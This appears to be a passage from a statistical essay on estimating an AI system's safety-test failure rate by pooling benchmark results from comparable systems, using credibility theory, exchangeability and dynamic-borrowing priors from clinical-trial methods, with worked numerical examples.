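The group average therefore counts as much as K tests of a developer's own system. A developer that finds a K of 65 implausible can, for example, ask whether the average for everyone else's systems is really as informative as 65 tests of its own.

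Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2024), in *Effective Experience Rating for Large Insurance Portfolios via Surrogate Modeling*, criticise Bühlmann's formula because it gives only an average, with no variance, quantiles or probabilities. The beta posterior in the Bayesian version gives all of these, including the probability that the true rate exceeds a release threshold of 10%.

| Standard deviation between systems | K | Z for 60 tests | Estimated failure rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
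|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,055 | 0.05 | 11.6% | 96% |
| 4 points | 65 | 0.48 | 8.6% | 27% |
| 8 points | 15.5 | 0.79 | 6.4% | 11% |

With a flat prior and no outside data, the last figure was about 13%. Borrowing from the group can therefore turn a fairly comfortable result into an uncomfortable one, or the reverse, depending on a number that the developer can't get from its own tests. Borrowing also narrows the range less than one might expect. For a standard deviation of 4 points, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 4.4% to 14.1%, compared with 1.8% to 13.7% under the flat prior. Most of the change is at the lower end, because the group data make a very low failure rate less plausible.

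Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues also object that a weighted average can perform poorly when the true relationship between a record and the best estimate isn't a straight line. Suppose that 20% of comparable systems have a strong filter and fail 4% of the time, while the other 80% lack one and fail 14% of the time. The mean and standard deviation are still 12% and 4 points, so Bühlmann's formula again gives 8.6% for 3 failures in 60. But no system in this group has a failure rate near 8.6%. Bayes' theorem gives a 75% chance that the developer's system is one of the 4% systems, and averaging the two rates by their probabilities gives about 6.4%.

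Six failures in 60, however, are much more likely from a system with a 14% failure rate than from one with a 4% rate, and the posterior mean would be 13.5%. That is higher than both the observed 10% and the group's 12%, so no credibility weight between 0 and 1 could produce it. A developer should therefore look at the individual scores behind a benchmark average, because the simple formula may be misleading when those scores form clusters.

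### Unequal numbers of tests

Bühlmann's original formula assumes the same exposure to risk in every period. That rarely holds for a business with a fleet of vehicles, which may insure 9 one year and 15 a few years later. The Bühlmann-Straub model therefore counts vehicle-years instead of years. As OpenActTexts explains, each year's average loss counts in proportion to the number of vehicles, and the weight becomes Z = M/(M + K), where M is the total number of vehicle-years. For robotaxis, M could be miles driven.

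For a developer, M is the total number of tests. If its system failed 2 of 20 tests in one round and 1 of 40 in the next, the simple average of the two rates is 6.25%. Weighting by the number of tests gives the correct 5%. The model assumes the system had the same failure rate in both rounds, which is doubtful if the developer made a safety fix between them.

A system's own results also get more weight when it has taken more tests. With a K of 65, Z is 0.48 for a system with 60 tests, 0.90 for one with 600, and more than 0.99 for one with 12,000, so the group average hardly affects a system that has already taken thousands of relevant tests. Sixty prompts that present 20 scenarios in three wordings each should count as about 20 tests. If the system fails one scenario in 20, counting 20 tests instead of 60 lowers Z from 0.48 to 0.24 and raises the estimated failure rate from 8.6% to 10.4%,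 which is above a threshold of 10%.

van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, show why insurers still need these weights. They worked with a European insurer's group life policies, whose customers are employers grouped by economic sector. Annual death rates among people of working age are between 0.01% and 1%, so a small sector can easily go years without a death. When an insurer sorts sectors by their raw records, many small ones land in the best risk group for this reason, and a single death can then move a sector from the best group to the worst. van Rijn and colleagues applied Bühlmann-Straub weights before sorting, and they report that the resulting groups were more stable over time than those from two methods without the weights. A ranking of AI systems by raw failure rates on small test sets would have the same weakness, with the least-tested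 systems crowding both ends.

In practice, K has to be estimated from data. Bühlmann ended his derivation by noting that nobody had yet tackled the problem of estimating the two variances. Observed rates vary more than true rates because chance adds to the real differences, so the standard solution subtracts the variance due to chance. If every system took the same number of tests, the between-system variance is the variance of the observed rates minus s²/n.

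Suppose ten comparable systems took the same 60 tests and their observed failure rates had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The variance is 33.6 squared points, and luck accounts for about 17.3 of them. Subtracting that leaves 16.3, so the true standard deviation is about 4 points. A developer that skipped the subtraction would use 5.8 points and give its own data too much weight. On a benchmark with 12,000 prompts, luck contributes so little that the observed spread nearly equals the true spread on that benchmark.

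The subtraction can produce a negative number. If the ten observed rates had a standard deviation of 4 points, luck alone could explain it, and the estimated between-system variance would be slightly below zero. OpenActTexts notes that the method can't be used in this case. Sixty tests per system may be too few to detect real differences, so a negative estimate doesn't establish that the systems are identical or justify giving all the weight to the group average.

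Ten systems are a small sample, even if each one's rate is measured perfectly. If true rates follow a bell curve and these ten have a standard deviation of 4 points, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the wider population runs from 2.8 to 7.3 points. The developer's estimate would be 9.9% at the lower end of that interval and 6.7% at the upper end. Reporting 8.6% without that range leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

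The group average is also uncertain, though this matters less. Whitney included this uncertainty in his formula, reasoning that an insurer should give more weight to a business's own record when the class average is based on little data. With ten systems and a standard deviation of 4 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Accounting for that error raises Z only from 0.48 to 0.50.

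### What shrinkage does to an unusual system

Statisticians call the movement of individual results toward a common value shrinkage. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved a surprising result about it. Suppose someone measures three or more quantities, with independent bell-curve errors that all have the same known variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. James and Stein showed that moving all the measurements toward a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Their formula keeps this fraction of each measurement's distance from the point:

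1 − (k − 2)σ²/S

Here k is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared distances. The formula barely moves the measurements when they are much more spread out than their errors can explain, because S is then large, and it moves them a long way when errors could explain most of the spread. The fraction is in effect an estimate of Z from the data. Bühlmann needed to assume that true rates come from a common distribution, but the James-Stein guarantee holds even for unrelated quantities. The improvement may then be tiny.

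Bradley Efron and Carl Morris gave the best-known demonstration in 1975, with baseball data. They used 18 major-league players' batting averages after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the averages toward the group mean cut the total squared error to less than a third of what the raw averages gave. But it barely improved the estimate for Roberto Clemente, who had the best start. He had hit .400, shrinkage lowered his estimate to about .290, and he went on to hit .346, about midway between the two.

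The guarantee applies to the total error over all the quantities, so some individual estimates can get worse. In the AI example, with 60 tests and a Z of 0.48, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error for systems whose true failure rate is between about 7% and 21%. Most systems are in that range, so the total falls. Shrinkage increases the error for systems outside it. A system that truly fails 25% of the time gets an estimate of 18% on average, and its typical error rises from 5.6 percentage points to 7.3. Estimates for exceptionally safe systems also get worse, but overstating their failure rates may only delay a release, whereas understating a dangerous system's rate can lead to its release to customers.

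Insurers have less reason to worry about this. An insurer with thousands of policies loses money on the customers it undercharges and makes it back on those it overcharges, and OpenActTexts describes getting the total of the estimates right as an important goal. A body that publishes estimates for many AI systems might reasonably care about total error too. But a developer is deciding about one system, and a better estimate for another developer's system won't compensate its customers for a worse estimate of its own.

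Bühlmann thought that minimising squared error was not enough to justify this kind of estimate. He offered another justification, which he credited to Paul Thyrion: the premiums from all policyholders with the same record should together cover their claims. Similarly, if many AI systems from the group each failed 3 of 60 tests, their true failure rates should average 8.6%. This is useful to a developer that knows nothing about its system beyond the 60 results. It doesn't hold for a subset that the developer can pick out on other grounds, such as systems that lack a filter the rest have, because the group and the developer's system are then no longer exchangeable.

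Efron and Morris proposed a partial remedy in the early 1970s by limiting how far shrinkage can move any one estimate. With a limit of one standard error, a system that failed 15 of 60 tests would get an estimate of 19.4% instead of 18.2%. The developer's own system, with 3 failures, would get 7.8% instead of 8.6%. The limit protects unusual cases but gives up some of the improvement in total error, so the person applying it has to decide how strict to make it.

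The same danger arises within a single system when the developer estimates each type of harm separately. Suppose all 3 failures were among 10 tests for data leakage, the group average for leakage is also 12%, and K is 65. Z is then only 0.13, and an observed failure rate of 30% becomes an estimate of 14.4%. This is the correct result for 10 tests, but a developer that saw 3 leaks in 10 attempts would be unwise to stop testing. If it ran 40 more leakage tests and the system kept failing at the same rate, the estimate would rise to 19.8%.

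## When results from other systems or tests count as exchangeable

A developer that uses Bühlmann's formula has already judged its system to be exchangeable with the systems behind the group average. Units, which can be single tests or whole systems, are exchangeable if someone who hasn't seen the results could swap their labels without changing what they expect. The formula can't be used to check this judgement, because the result can be calculated whether a medical chatbot is averaged with other medical chatbots or with coding agents.

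### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a developer about to run two tests knows that its system's failure rate is either 3% or 21% and thinks the two rates equally likely. The probability that the system fails the first test and passes the second is the average of 0.03 × 0.97 and 0.21 × 0.79, or 9.75%. The probability that it passes the first and fails the second is also 9.75%. Since the order makes no difference, the two tests are exchangeable.

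The tests aren't independent, however. Before any results, the probability of failing the second test is 12%. If the system fails the first, that probability rises to 18.75%, because the failure makes the 21% rate more likely. Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that full independence would mean that one observation gave no information about the next. The tests are independent only once the failure rate is fixed, which the standard confidence intervals also assume.

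In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable series has this structure, provided that it could continue indefinitely. For pass/fail tests with k failures in n, the theorem is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

Anyone who considers the tests exchangeable should reason as if someone had drawn a failure rate θ from a prior distribution π and then run independent tests at that rate. The observed share of failures would approach θ in the long run. The theorem is about the observer's expectations, not about how the world produces the data. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn containing an unknown mix of balls. An observer should reason as if someone had picked the mix at random, even though nobody did.

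The same argument works with whole systems in place of tests. If a developer considers the true failure rates θ₁, θ₂, … of different systems exchangeable, it should treat them as independent draws from a common distribution g that it doesn't know:

p(θ₁, …, θⱼ) = ∫ g(θ₁) × … × g(θⱼ) dΠ(g)

Here Π describes the developer's uncertainty about g. Partial pooling estimates each system from its own data and the group's. It uses g as the prior for each system and infers g from the data on all of them, which justifies using other developers' results. The theorem guarantees only that some g exists, so giving g the shape of a beta distribution or a bell curve is a further assumption. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* describes the bell curve as the conventional choice in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from several studies.

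A developer doesn't need to assume that the benchmark's systems are a random sample from a population of AI systems. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* calls the same assumption about medical studies a common misinterpretation.

### Exchangeable systems can differ

Systems with failure rates of 2% and 30% can be exchangeable if the developer has no idea beforehand which is which. In 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to a well-known paper that relied on exchangeability, questioning whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when they differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, answers that Kempthorne had confused "exchangeable" with "identical".

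*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a worked solution to a textbook exercise, concerns the divorce rates of eight US states, including Utah and Nevada, with the names removed. The rates are exchangeable because even a reader who knows that Nevada's is unusually high has no reason to expect it at any particular place in the list. They are no longer exchangeable once the reader learns that the last rate is Nevada's.

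A developer may know little about how other systems differ, but it always knows which system is its own, and it usually knows a good deal about that system's safeguards and training. A commenter on Gelman's post argued that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use. If someone knows nothing about a clinical trial except that it is in a database, it is exchangeable with every other trial there. Once they learn that it is a phase 2 trial, it is exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials. Gelman's own comments suggest a limit to this choice, because treating units as exchangeable despite a recorded difference amounts to assuming that the difference has exactly zero effect, which is almost never true.

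### Exchangeability within subgroups

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, by Lindley and Novick (1981), is the classic treatment of known differences. They describe inference as using data on a set of units to draw a conclusion about one further unit, and they complain that standard methods concentrate on the data and neglect its link to the further unit. For an AI developer, the further unit is its own system.

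Lindley and Novick's main example has 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment. The recovery rate was 50% with the treatment and 40% without it. But among men the rates were 60% with the treatment and 70% without it, and among women they were 20% and 30%. The treatment looks better overall only because most of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often either way. Lindley and Novick judge a new patient exchangeable with earlier ones of the same sex who had the same treatment, so they advise against the treatment even for someone whose sex is unknown.

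They then apply the same numbers to plants, replacing treatment and no treatment with a white and a black variety, recovery with high yield, and sex with height. Here a farmer should use the overall figures and plant the white variety, because height is a result of the variety. The two tables are identical, so the opposite advice can only come from a judgement about exchangeability.

A developer comparing two safeguards across published results should compare agents with agents and chatbots with chatbots, because developers choose the type of system before the safeguard. It shouldn't match systems on how often they refuse requests, because the safeguard itself changes that.

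Units are conditionally exchangeable if they are exchangeable only with units that share the same known feature. When that feature sorts them into groups, and units can be swapped within a group but not between groups, statisticians call them partially exchangeable. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where pupils may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. De Finetti's theorem then gives each group its own distribution. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes ordinary exchangeability as the special case that ignores which group a unit came from.

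Partial exchangeability doesn't imply that similar groups behave alike, a limitation Campbell, Syed and colleagues (2019) criticize in *Local Exchangeability*. If a developer sorts systems into five levels of filter strength, partial exchangeability alone gives it no reason to expect level 4 to resemble level 5 more than level 1. The developer needs a model that connects the groups, and Gelman recommends including the known difference, here filter strength, as a predictor in the hierarchical model. Sorting also leaves little data in each group, since ten systems in five groups average only two per group.

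Exchangeability also depends on which quantity is being estimated. Lindley and Novick describe a patient from a city where a disease may be more common than in the existing data. A doctor could still expect a diagnostic test to detect the disease in the same share of people who have it. Likewise, a developer could accept a benchmark's figures for how often a judge model misses unsafe responses without using the benchmark's average failure rate to estimate its own system's.

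### Other systems, other tests and earlier versions

Other systems' results on a developer's in-house tests may not be exchangeable with those of the developer's own system because of how the developer wrote the tests. If it builds the 60 tests around weaknesses it has already found in its own system, they will be harder for that system than for competitors' systems, and the competitors' results will be a poor guide to how the developer's system will perform.

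When the results come from the same system on other tests, the tests have to be exchangeable. The developer can ask whether it would expect the same result from one more in-house test as from a benchmark prompt drawn at random. The developer probably wouldn't if the in-house tests are long conversations in Malay and the benchmark consists of single questions in English.

It may be enough to assume only that the difference between two systems is exchangeable. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains that standard meta-analysis treats the difference between two treatments as exchangeable across studies, but usually not the absolute results of either one. For example, some studies of gum surgery involve deeper defects or more skilled surgeons, which changes the results of both treatments. A developer can apply the same idea by running a freely available model as a comparison. Suppose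 the developer's system fails 4% of the benchmark and the comparison model fails 12%, so the system's odds of failure are about 0.31 times the comparison model's. If the comparison model fails 9 of the 60 in-house tests, or 15%, the same ratio predicts an in-house failure rate of about 5% for the developer's system. This assumes that the ratio is the same in both settings, but the failure rates can differ. The prediction is also rough because the comparison model's in-house failure rate comes from only 60 tests.

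Treating earlier versions of a system as exchangeable ignores their order. When each version fixes faults in the last, version 9 is probably more informative about version 10 than version 1 is, but exchangeability makes them equally informative. Another commenter on Gelman's post objected that anyone who assumes exchangeability has to treat 12 failures in a row the same as 12 scattered failures. In the developer's example, suppose the 3 failures came in the last 3 of the 60 tests, just after an update. If order didn't matter, the chance of all 3 falling there would be 1 in 34,220. A developer that reported only "3 in 60" would leave out the clearest sign that the update had made the system worse.

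### What breaks exchangeability

*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (Huang, Lee and He, 2026) distinguishes two problems with outside medical data: a different mix of patients and a different risk for the same kind of patient. Reweighting the outside data can correct the mix but not the risk. Models built on an early phase of a long-running Alzheimer's study were good at ranking the dementia risk of patients who joined in later phases, but they consistently overestimated that risk. A benchmark could likewise rank AI systems correctly but give the wrong failure rates. Reweighting its hazard categories to match a product's actual use wouldn't correct for stronger safeguards or a stricter judge.

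Systems that share a base model can make the group look more uniform than it is. Suppose all ten systems on a benchmark are fine-tuned versions of one model, and their true failure rates vary by only about 1 point around 12%. Bühlmann's formula would then give the developer's own 60 tests a weight of 0.05, for an estimate of 11.6%. That is reasonable if the developer's system uses the same base model. If it doesn't, the weight should depend on how much failure rates vary between base models, and the ten systems provide data on only one. Shared training data can have the same effect and is harder for outsiders to detect.

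Developers may also publish only their good scores. Suppose true failure rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points, but only systems with below-average rates appear in public. The published systems would have a mean of about 8.8% and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, making systems look safer and more uniform than they are. Estimates that draw on this group would fall from 8.6% to about 7.6% for a system with 3 failures in 60, and from 13.4% to 10.7% for one with 9 failures in 60. Selective publication therefore lowers the estimate more for systems that fail more often.

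If developers tune their systems on a benchmark, the systems may stay exchangeable with one another while the benchmark's prompts stop being exchangeable with new ones. If tuning lowered the average failure rate from 18% to 12%, for example, the lower figure would understate how often the same systems fail on new tests. A developer that hadn't tuned its own system would have a second reason not to compare it with the rest, because it wouldn't be exchangeable with the tuned systems.

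Sometimes a developer knows before testing that its system differs from the others in the group. If it is the only one that can send emails, for example, its results can't be treated as exchangeable with theirs. Adding email access as a predictor doesn't help, because no other system has it and so the group's data can't be used to estimate its effect. The developer then has to rely on its own tests or on an explicit judgement about the size of the effect. It should write that judgement down before testing, because it will more easily think of differences that favour its system.

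### An average that describes no system

Suppose half of the comparable systems have true failure rates of 3% and half have rates of 21%. The mean is 12% and the standard deviation is 9 points, so Bühlmann's K is 12 and 60 in-house tests get a weight of 0.83. If the system fails 3 of them, the credibility estimate of its failure rate is 6.2%. Bayes' theorem with the two rates gives a 99.7% chance that the system belongs to the 3% cluster, and a posterior mean of 3.1%.

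| Failures in 60 tests | Chance of belonging to the 21% cluster | Posterior mean | Credibility estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 17% | 6.1% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 64% | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 7 | 94% | 19.9% | 11.7% |

When the number of failures rises from 5 to 6, the posterior mean more than doubles, while the credibility estimate rises by 1.4 points. At 6 failures, neither estimate matches the failure rate of a real system. The developer would do better to report a 64% chance that its system fails 21% of the time, which is also the chance that the system's failure rate exceeds a release threshold of 10%.

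This mixture doesn't violate exchangeability if nobody knows which cluster the developer's system belongs to. Gelman recommends a mixture model when some units resemble each other and others are very different. If the developer knows that the 21% systems lack a filter and that its own system lacks one too, the 3% systems are no longer relevant. A system with a 21% failure rate would fail 3 or fewer of 60 tests about once in 1,800 times, so the developer should look for an explanation, such as easier tests or a more lenient judge.

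The 99.7% also depends on whether the two failure rates apply to the in-house tests. Suppose those tests are easier, so that systems from the worse cluster fail 10% of them and systems from the better cluster fail 1.3%. The same 3 failures would then imply a 70% chance that the system belongs to the worse cluster. Experiments are needed to find out whether failure rates shift like this between settings.

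### Few systems and an uncertain spread

Gelman says that if the units are unrelated, their results will probably differ widely and the model will do little pooling. This protects against borrowing from the wrong group only if there are enough systems to estimate the between-system variance well. Suppose a developer finds only four comparable systems, with failure rates of 8%, 10%, 14% and 16%. If true rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 2.1 to 13.6 percentage points. The estimate for a system that failed 3 of 60 tests would be 10.6% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points and 5.5% with one of 13.6.

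With so few systems, the results depend heavily on the prior for the between-group standard deviation. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that a flat prior on it works only with at least three groups. With one or two, the estimated standard deviation is infinite, so the model doesn't pool at all. With four or five, Gelman worries that the model will overestimate it and pool too little. Small values are also hard to exclude, because the data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero.

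Gelman illustrates the problem with the effects of coaching for a US college admissions test at eight schools. Under a flat prior, the data supported standard deviations between schools from zero to about 20 points, with some chance of larger values. An inverse-gamma prior, which statisticians often choose for convenience and describe as uninformative, gave lower values and pulled the schools' results closer together. For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends half-t priors, which are highest at zero and decline slowly. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

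A single outside source provides no information about how much results vary between studies. Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, examined a 20-patient trial of a drug for a rare childhood kidney disease, along with observational data from 70 other patients. With a flat prior on the average effect, the posterior for this variation was identical to its prior. The 70 outside patients were worth about 46, 27 or 13 trial patients when that prior had a scale of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, respectively.

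Their formula also shows why even a very large benchmark leaves uncertainty about a new source. If s is the standard error of the outside result and τ is the standard deviation of true results between sources, the variance of a prediction for the new source is s² + 2τ². The τ² term counts twice because both sources may differ from the unknown average. Suppose a system fails 4% of a benchmark, and its true failure rates on different sets of tests have a standard deviation of 3 points. The prediction for the in-house rate then has a standard deviation of 4.6 points with 120 benchmark prompts and 4.2 points with 12,000.

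Overestimating the spread usually reduces accuracy less than underestimating it does, but it isn't always the cautious choice. If a developer's own result is 5% and the group average is 12%, assuming a larger spread gives more weight to the developer's own, more favorable result. The developer should then show the estimate under several priors, including one with a small spread.

### What checks can and cannot find

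Gelman's 2006 paper treats any weak prior as provisional. After fitting the model, the analyst should check whether the results make sense and change the prior if they don't. A predictive check does this systematically by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. In the two-cluster case, a beta distribution with the right mean and standard deviation would put about 40% of systems between 7% and 17%. If none of ten real systems fell in that range, that would be strong evidence against the model, because the chance of this under the model is about 0.6%. With only four systems, the chance is 13%, so the developer could easily miss the clusters.

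Another check is to leave out one system at a time, predict its failure rate from the others, and count how often the prediction interval contains the actual result. This also needs many systems. If the nominal 95% intervals capture only 80% of new systems, and the misses are independent, ten systems will still produce at most one miss about 38% of the time.

Even with hundreds of systems, both checks test only whether the systems in the data resemble one another. If developers publish only below-average failure rates, the model can predict each published system accurately from the rest and still be wrong about the unpublished ones. The predictions will also match the data if every developer has tuned on the benchmark, or if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* states that exchangeability between the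 trials in a meta-analysis "is not verifiable".

The developer's own 60 results are the only direct evidence of whether its system fits the group, and some methods automatically borrow less when those results differ from the group's. But 60 tests can reveal only a large difference. If the group has a mean failure rate of 12% and a standard deviation of 4 points, a system drawn from it would fail 3 or fewer of 60 tests about 14% of the time. The developer's system could therefore be either an ordinary member of the group or an unusually safe one.

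## Methods that borrow less when the two sources disagree

Suppose a developer's system fails 6 of 60 in-house tests, while comparable systems have an average failure rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across systems. A system drawn from that group would fail 6 or more of 60 tests about 0.6% of the time. Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict, meaning that the developer's own results would be very unlikely if the outside data applied. Bühlmann's formula doesn't adjust for this conflict, because the weight it gives the developer's results depends only on the number of tests and the spread between systems. The weight would be the same after 1 failure or 20. Here K is 195, so the weight is 0.24 and the estimate is 3.9%, compared with the observed 10%.

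Medical statisticians face the same problem when they add patients from earlier trials to a small new one. Many now use dynamic borrowing, which gives the outside data less influence when the new results disagree with it. Priors that do this include the power prior, the commensurate prior, the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior and the exchangeable-nonexchangeable mixture. The arithmetic carries over easily to AI safety tests, since a patient responding to a drug and a system failing a test are both yes/no outcomes, but the evidence on how well the methods perform comes from real and simulated clinical data.

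### The power prior

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the outside data, meaning their probability under each possible failure rate, to an exponent between 0 and 1:

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

Here θ is the failure rate, D₀ is the outside data, a₀ is the exponent, and π₀ is the prior before seeing the outside data. An exponent of 0 discards the outside data, and an exponent of 1 gives them the same weight as the developer's own. As *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains, borrowing from n₀ outside patients in effect adds a₀ × n₀ patients to the new trial.

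If we treat the benchmark in the example as 20 failures in 1,000 tests and π₀ adds no imaginary tests, the estimate is (6 + 20a₀)/(60 + 1,000a₀). Exponents of 1, 0.1 and 0 give 2.5%, 5% and 10%. An exponent of 0.195 makes the benchmark count as 195 tests and gives exactly the credibility estimate of 3.9%. With a fixed exponent, the power prior is therefore another form of Bühlmann's weight, and it doesn't borrow less when the two sources disagree either.

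The analyst has to estimate the exponent from the data if the benchmark's weight is to fall when the two sources disagree. One method picks the value that makes the developer's own results most probable. In the example that value is about 0.018, so the 1,000 benchmark tests count as 18 and the estimate is 8.2%. Another method gives the exponent its own prior and averages over its possible values.

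Choosing the exponent from the data can make borrowing close to all-or-nothing. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) applied the method to a planned trial of 40 children, using results from 40 adults, 12 of whom (30%) had responded to the same drug. Any result from 9 to 16 responders among the children led to full borrowing, so the adult data kept their full weight even when 40% of the children responded.

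### The commensurate prior

Brian Hobbs and colleagues introduced the commensurate prior in 2011. It gives the two sources separate failure rates and assumes that the developer's rate lies somewhere near the outside one:

θ_own ~ N(θ_outside, d²)

N stands for a bell curve, and d is the typical distance between the two rates. A small d keeps the estimates of the two rates close together, but when d is large, the developer's result barely changes. Analysts usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a bell curve on that scale can't produce failure rates below 0 or above 1.

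On the log-odds scale, the in-house result is −2.20 with a standard error of 0.43, and the benchmark result is −3.89 with a standard error of 0.23. The estimated failure rate is 3.0% if d is 0.1 and 7.9% if d is 1. The value of d that best fits the two results is about 1.6, which gives 9.1%. With only one outside source, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior for d.

The power prior and the commensurate prior are more alike than they look. Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, set out the formula that connects them when there is one outside source:

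a₀ = 1/(1 + 2n₁τ²/σ₁²)

In this formula, n₁ is the number of outside observations, σ₁² is the variance of a single observation, and τ is the standard deviation of true results between sources. In the commensurate prior, d² equals 2τ², so a d of 1 in the example corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05. The match is exact only for measurements that follow a bell curve. Applied to the pass/fail counts, that exponent gives an estimate of 6.4% instead of 7.9%, so the estimate depends on the developer's choice of scale as well as its choice of prior.

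### The robust meta-analytic-predictive prior

A meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior describes what the results of earlier trials imply about the next one, assuming that all of them are exchangeable. For a developer, it is the predicted distribution of failure rates for one more system from the group. Heinz Schmidli and colleagues made it robust in 2014 by mixing it with a vague prior:

π(θ) = w × π_MAP(θ) + (1 − w) × π_vague(θ)

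The weight w is the probability, judged before testing, that the new system belongs with the others. After testing, Bayes' theorem updates it:

w* = w·z_MAP / (w·z_MAP + (1 − w)·z_vague)

Each z is the probability of the developer's actual results under that part of the prior. Suppose w is 0.8, the MAP part is a beta distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the vague part treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability of 6 failures in 60 is 0.41% under the MAP part and 1.64% under the vague part. The results are therefore about four times as likely under the vague part, which offsets the MAP part's initial 4 to 1 advantage and leaves each with about half the weight. The MAP part alone gives an estimated failure rate of 3.9% and the vague part gives 11.3%, so the combined estimate is 7.6%.

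| Failures in 60 tests | Credibility estimate | Weight left on the group prior | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 99% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 95% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 75% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 50% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 4.3% | 24% | 10.8% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 3% | 15.8% |

With 1 failure, the two methods' estimates agree. By 9 failures, the mixture has almost stopped borrowing. Its estimate is slightly above the observed 15% because the flat prior still adds two imaginary tests.

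The mixture estimate limits the bias. If the system's true failure rate is 5%, the credibility estimate averages 2.7% over repeated sets of 60 tests and the mixture estimate averages 3.4%. If the true rate is 10%, the averages are 3.9% and 8.5%. The credibility estimate gets worse as the system departs further from the group. The mixture estimate is about 1.5 points too low on average in both cases, so it still makes the systems look safer than they are.

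As in the earlier case of two clusters, however, a single figure describes the result poorly. The posterior has one peak near 3.5% and a smaller one near 10%, and 7.6% is close to the low point between them. The true rate has a 29% chance of being above 10%.

The result also depends on the initial weight on the group and the width of the vague prior, neither of which the data can determine. With an initial weight of 0.95, the estimate is 5.2%, and with 0.5 it is 9.8%. If the developer keeps the initial weight at 0.8 but assumes that no system fails more than half the time, and so spreads the vague prior evenly from 0% to 50%, the probability of 6 failures under that prior doubles. The group's weight then drops to 33% and the estimate rises to 8.8%.

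A developer unsure of w might give it a prior of its own. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *WAIC-Optimized Weight Gating for Mixture Priors in External Data Borrowing*, prove that the estimate of θ is then the same as if w were fixed at that prior's average. A developer that treats every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets the same 9.8% as one that sets w to 0.5.

### The exchangeable-nonexchangeable mixture

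Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues published the exchangeable-nonexchangeable model, or EXNEX, in 2016. It suits basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases at once, some of which may respond quite differently from the rest. Every unit in the analysis, here every AI system, gets its own chance of not belonging to the group:

θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²) with probability qⱼ

θⱼ ~ N(mⱼ, vⱼ) with probability 1 − qⱼ

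Here θⱼ is the log-odds of failure for system j, μ and τ are the group's mean and spread, and mⱼ and vⱼ define a separate, usually vague, prior for that system. If μ and τ were known, an 80% chance of belonging to the group and a flat separate prior would give the developer's system the same 7.6% as the robust MAP prior.

EXNEX and the robust MAP prior differ when one of the other systems is an outlier. Suppose nine systems have an average failure rate of 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a tenth fails 20% of the time. The ten together have a mean of 3.8% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so K falls from 195 to about 10, which nearly eliminates borrowing for every system. The credibility estimate for 6 failures in 60 rises to 9.1%. EXNEX can assign the outlier its own prior and keep the other nine close together. A robust MAP prior built from all ten would start from the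 inflated spread, since it allows only the developer's own system to be treated as separate from the group.

### Why borrowing can't reduce both kinds of error

A regulator will usually ask how often a method leads to the wrong decision. In a drug trial, a false positive (or type I error) is the approval of a drug that doesn't work, and power is the chance of approving one that does. When a developer wants to show that its system's failure rate is below 10%, a false positive is the approval of a system whose rate is 10% or higher. Dynamic borrowing seems to offer more power without more false positives, because it uses the outside data when they fit and drops them when they don't.

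Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that borrowing outside data cannot increase power under strict control of false positives, in the usual case where a best test exists. The outside data are fixed before the new trial starts, so any borrowing rule, however complicated, only determines which new results count as a success. For a one-sided claim about a pass/fail rate, statisticians already know which set of results gives the most power at a given false-positive rate. Finding that set requires no outside data, so a borrowing rule can at best reproduce it.

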